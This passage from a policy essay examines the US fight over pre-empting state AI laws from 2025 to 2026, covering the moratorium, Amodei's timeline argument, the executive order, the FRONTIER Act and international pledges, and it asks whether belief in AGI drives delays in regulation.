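Supporters complained most about a patchwork of rules. States and localities had passed or were considering about 1,000 bills on AI, and a small firm selling the same hiring software across the country might have to satisfy fifty sets of requirements. This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, whether or not AI improves further, but a much weaker one for a decade with no standard.

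They also appealed to competition with China. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, quoted in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, warned that the mass of state bills could hold the country back while competition for "global AI supremacy" was intensifying. That phrase can mean selling more software than China does, or it can mean reaching superintelligence first. A country that loses six months in an ordinary market can catch up, but someone who thinks the first superintelligence will decide the contest permanently will consider a six-month delay unacceptable. On that assumption, almost any rule is too great a burden, and the argument becomes one about the race to AGI.

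Opponents talked mainly about present harms. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A majority of Republican governors wrote to Congress against the measure, as did parents whose children had died after being harmed online. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes one of these parents, a mother from Florida, calling the measure "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

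Republican dissenters also raised concerns about jobs and states' rights. After the vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman, wrote that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

### Amodei's argument from short timelines

In a *New York Times* article in June 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used a forecast of rapid change to argue against the moratorium, which he called "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes his argument that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". If that change took two years, the moratorium would have continued for another eight.

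Amodei's conclusion depended on both the forecast and his assumption that Congress had no plan, so that suspending state laws would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reported that he wanted a federal transparency standard. He later repeated that he preferred one federal approach to a patchwork, but said AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic therefore backed a California law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year. Amodei denied that such a law would give China the lead, and thought the real danger was selling China advanced American chips.

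Fast progress can also be a reason to hold off, because a law written for this year's models may miss next year's risks. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cited Collingridge's dilemma and explained why Anthropic had not pressed for stricter rules in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. The company had also learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could lead a company to put most of its effort into things that turned out to matter little, and a company can change its policy far more easily than a legislature can change a law. So Anthropic supported transparency, which would produce evidence for better laws later.

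By 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, had shown that advanced AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane.

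This is an unusually candid account of deferral by someone who expected a transition soon. He waited because too little was known, used the time to collect information, and said when the waiting should end. His account is also a warning, because he wrote that even the measures policymakers were now considering were at least a year behind the technology, which means that the danger arrived before the power to block a release existed. It is hard to say whether binding rules in 2024 would have helped, since his fear that they would miss the real risks may have been justified.

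Amodei would still postpone some measures. He would hold back stricter controls until AI looks less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material. He wants wage insurance and incentives against layoffs, but would introduce permanent income support only if demand for labour underwent a large and lasting fall. Unlike Altman's 2021 plan, the essay gives no figure that would trigger the payments, so politicians could argue for years about whether the condition had been met.

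Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the CEO's proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. An established company may well cope better with testing requirements than its rivals, which is a good reason to let somebody else draft the tests. But Anthropic's possible self-interest doesn't change the fact that a ten-year ban on state laws would last well beyond the end of a two-year forecast.

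### From legislation to executive orders

By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he declared that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He objected to having fifty different regimes, to states regulating beyond their borders, and to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results.

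The order did not suspend any law. It tried to make state laws expensive to keep:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Other agencies had to consider giving some grants only to states that passed no such laws or agreed not to enforce them while the money lasted.
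- Two federal commissions had to look for ways to override state laws under existing federal powers.

The president also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. He told them to exempt state rules on child safety, most data-centre matters, and the states' own use of AI. Child safety had been one of Blackburn's main objections in July, so the administration may have learnt from the defeat.

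Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers what happened next. In March 2026 the White House published the framework it wanted Congress to adopt, a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power either.

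Colorado replaced its AI law before a court could rule on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought over it. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, relies mainly on notices and, according to EPIC, removes many of the safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure appears to have succeeded, although Polis, a Democrat, had supported the moratorium a year earlier and may have wanted a weaker law anyway.

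ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to. New York and Illinois had joined California in passing transparency laws for advanced AI. The threat of lost money and lawsuits may have discouraged some legislators, but it did not cause the general pause that Congress had refused to impose.

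### Where the matter stands in December 2026

The main proposal in Congress is now much narrower than the moratorium. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and make rules for companies that use AI.

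On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that federal law would set only a minimum, as it does for wages, where a state can require employers to pay more than the federal rate but not less. A state could then keep a law that protected people better than the federal one, but someone would have to decide which law was better if, say, one required more audits and the other required faster reports.

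Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, though AI was rarely the leading issue in the campaign. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects support for heavy regulation but points out that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. No federal statute currently suspends state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast still lists a court ruling on the administration's theories as something to watch for.

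### Is the race an excuse?

Critics such as the AI Now Institute think the promise of AGI lets governments and companies set aside every other aim. Applied to this dispute, their argument is that a race to AGI gives politicians a permanent excuse not to regulate. They can say that America must not slow down if China is close behind, and that rules might waste the lead if China is far behind. Because this reasoning opposes regulation in either case, it does not really depend on how close China is.

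The December order fits this description fairly well. It treats freedom from regulation as a condition of winning, but does not estimate how long any state law would delay an American laboratory. A notice telling job applicants that software has ranked them would presumably cause no delay. The order also does not define winning, so nobody could tell when the race was over and the rules could return.

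A defender could answer that a lead is useful because it gives a country room to be careful, as MacAskill and Moorhouse have suggested. This is a serious argument, but it requires a plan for using the lead, and neither the moratorium nor the order contains one.

The administration sued a state, threatened to withhold money and claimed new powers for federal agencies, so "inaction" is also the wrong word for what it did. The critics could more accurately say that the race gave one level of government a reason to stop another from acting. The race in the order is for dominance in AI generally, and politicians could make the same argument about batteries or computer chips without believing that machines will ever outthink people.

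### People who reject the forecast

If belief in AGI makes people put off regulation, those who do not believe in it should be more willing to regulate, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not fit this pattern neatly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the forecast of a sudden transition and expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners needed many years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor think hospitals, courts and companies will adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, giving people time to respond.

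They therefore oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful models to a few approved companies. Such restrictions might make sense if superintelligence were imminent, but otherwise they would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few firms. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing now to limit harms that nobody can predict in detail. A government can require companies to report incidents, protect employees who expose wrongdoing, hire technical experts and strengthen defences against cyberattacks. Most of these measures are worth having whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

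The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change is mixed. Amodei reports that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies. That is very fast adoption, though in the firms best placed to adopt it. Low American unemployment is more consistent with slow change elsewhere. Their policy proposals depend less than their forecast on how quickly change comes. Amodei expects the transition soon and Narayanan and Kapoor do not, but all three recommend incident reporting and better information for governments. They disagree with him about whether the state should be able to block a model's release.

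Slow change doesn't justify a moratorium either. If companies will spend decades working out how to use AI, states can try different rules and learn from one another's mistakes. A ten-year ban on enforcement would have prevented much of that learning.

*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) contradicts the critics by arguing that belief in AGI produces too much regulation. According to the article, the forecast starts an unnecessary debate because people who imagine an all-powerful machine demand sweeping controls on AI as such, when society could deal with particular uses through more ordinary rules.

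Amodei's proposals are some evidence for the claim that belief in powerful AI leads to more regulation. He wants the government to be able to stop a product from reaching the market, and says his expectations about AI are the reason. Fear of catastrophe also lay behind some of the state laws that the moratorium would have suspended. But whether such regulation is excessive depends on whether the danger is real. The claim also doesn't explain the Colorado law that the president singled out, which legislators passed because they were worried about discrimination by software already in use.

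### Deadlines abroad

Governments outside the United States have been no more consistent about how urgently AI needs regulating. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not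 sign.

Guterres cannot enforce any date he names. The companies could have committed to dates but did not, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expect enormous changes within a few years. If companies promise testing without setting a date, the testing can easily end up happening after the transition without anyone having decided to postpone it. Because the declaration sets no dates, Amodei's signature fits poorly with his essay from five months earlier, though a company that wants binding rules may still sign a weak declaration because it is the only one available.

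### What caused the attempt

The American documents do not show that belief in a coming transition caused the attempt to suspend state laws. The House text never mentions such a transition. The president's order gives its reasons at some length: rivalry, inconsistent rules, supposed bias and interstate commerce. Some of those who drafted these texts may have had superintelligence in mind without writing it down, but showing that would require their correspondence or testimony from someone present at the drafting.

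Opinions about timing also don't predict who wanted to wait. Amodei expected transformative AI within two years and wanted rules sooner, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow change and opposed drastic rules. These few prominent writers are not a sample of legislators, but they are enough to refute the claim that anyone who expects a Singularity will want to leave politics until afterwards. What people expect from a Singularity matters more than when they expect it. Someone who mainly fears that China will get there first has a reason to remove rules, while someone who mainly fears the AI itself has a reason to add them.

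Federal proposals to override state laws also became more modest as AI became more capable. Congress considered a ten-year suspension in May 2025 and a three-year one in June 2026, and the latest version would let stronger state laws stand. By June 2026 the administration had also issued an order that Amodei welcomed as a step towards a greater role for government in AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the approach of powerful AI made governments wait. Ordinary politics explains much of this change, since Republicans had few votes to spare in 2025 and lost the House in 2026. It would also explain much of the original attempt. Companies dislike having fifty sets of rules, and Blackburn's statement shows that senators were already thinking about federal laws that would override state rules on privacy and children's safety, two subjects unrelated to AGI.

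The race with China more plausibly mattered, because the president gave it as his main reason and built a policy on it. But the order doesn't show whether he would have left the states alone if he had no rival to cite.
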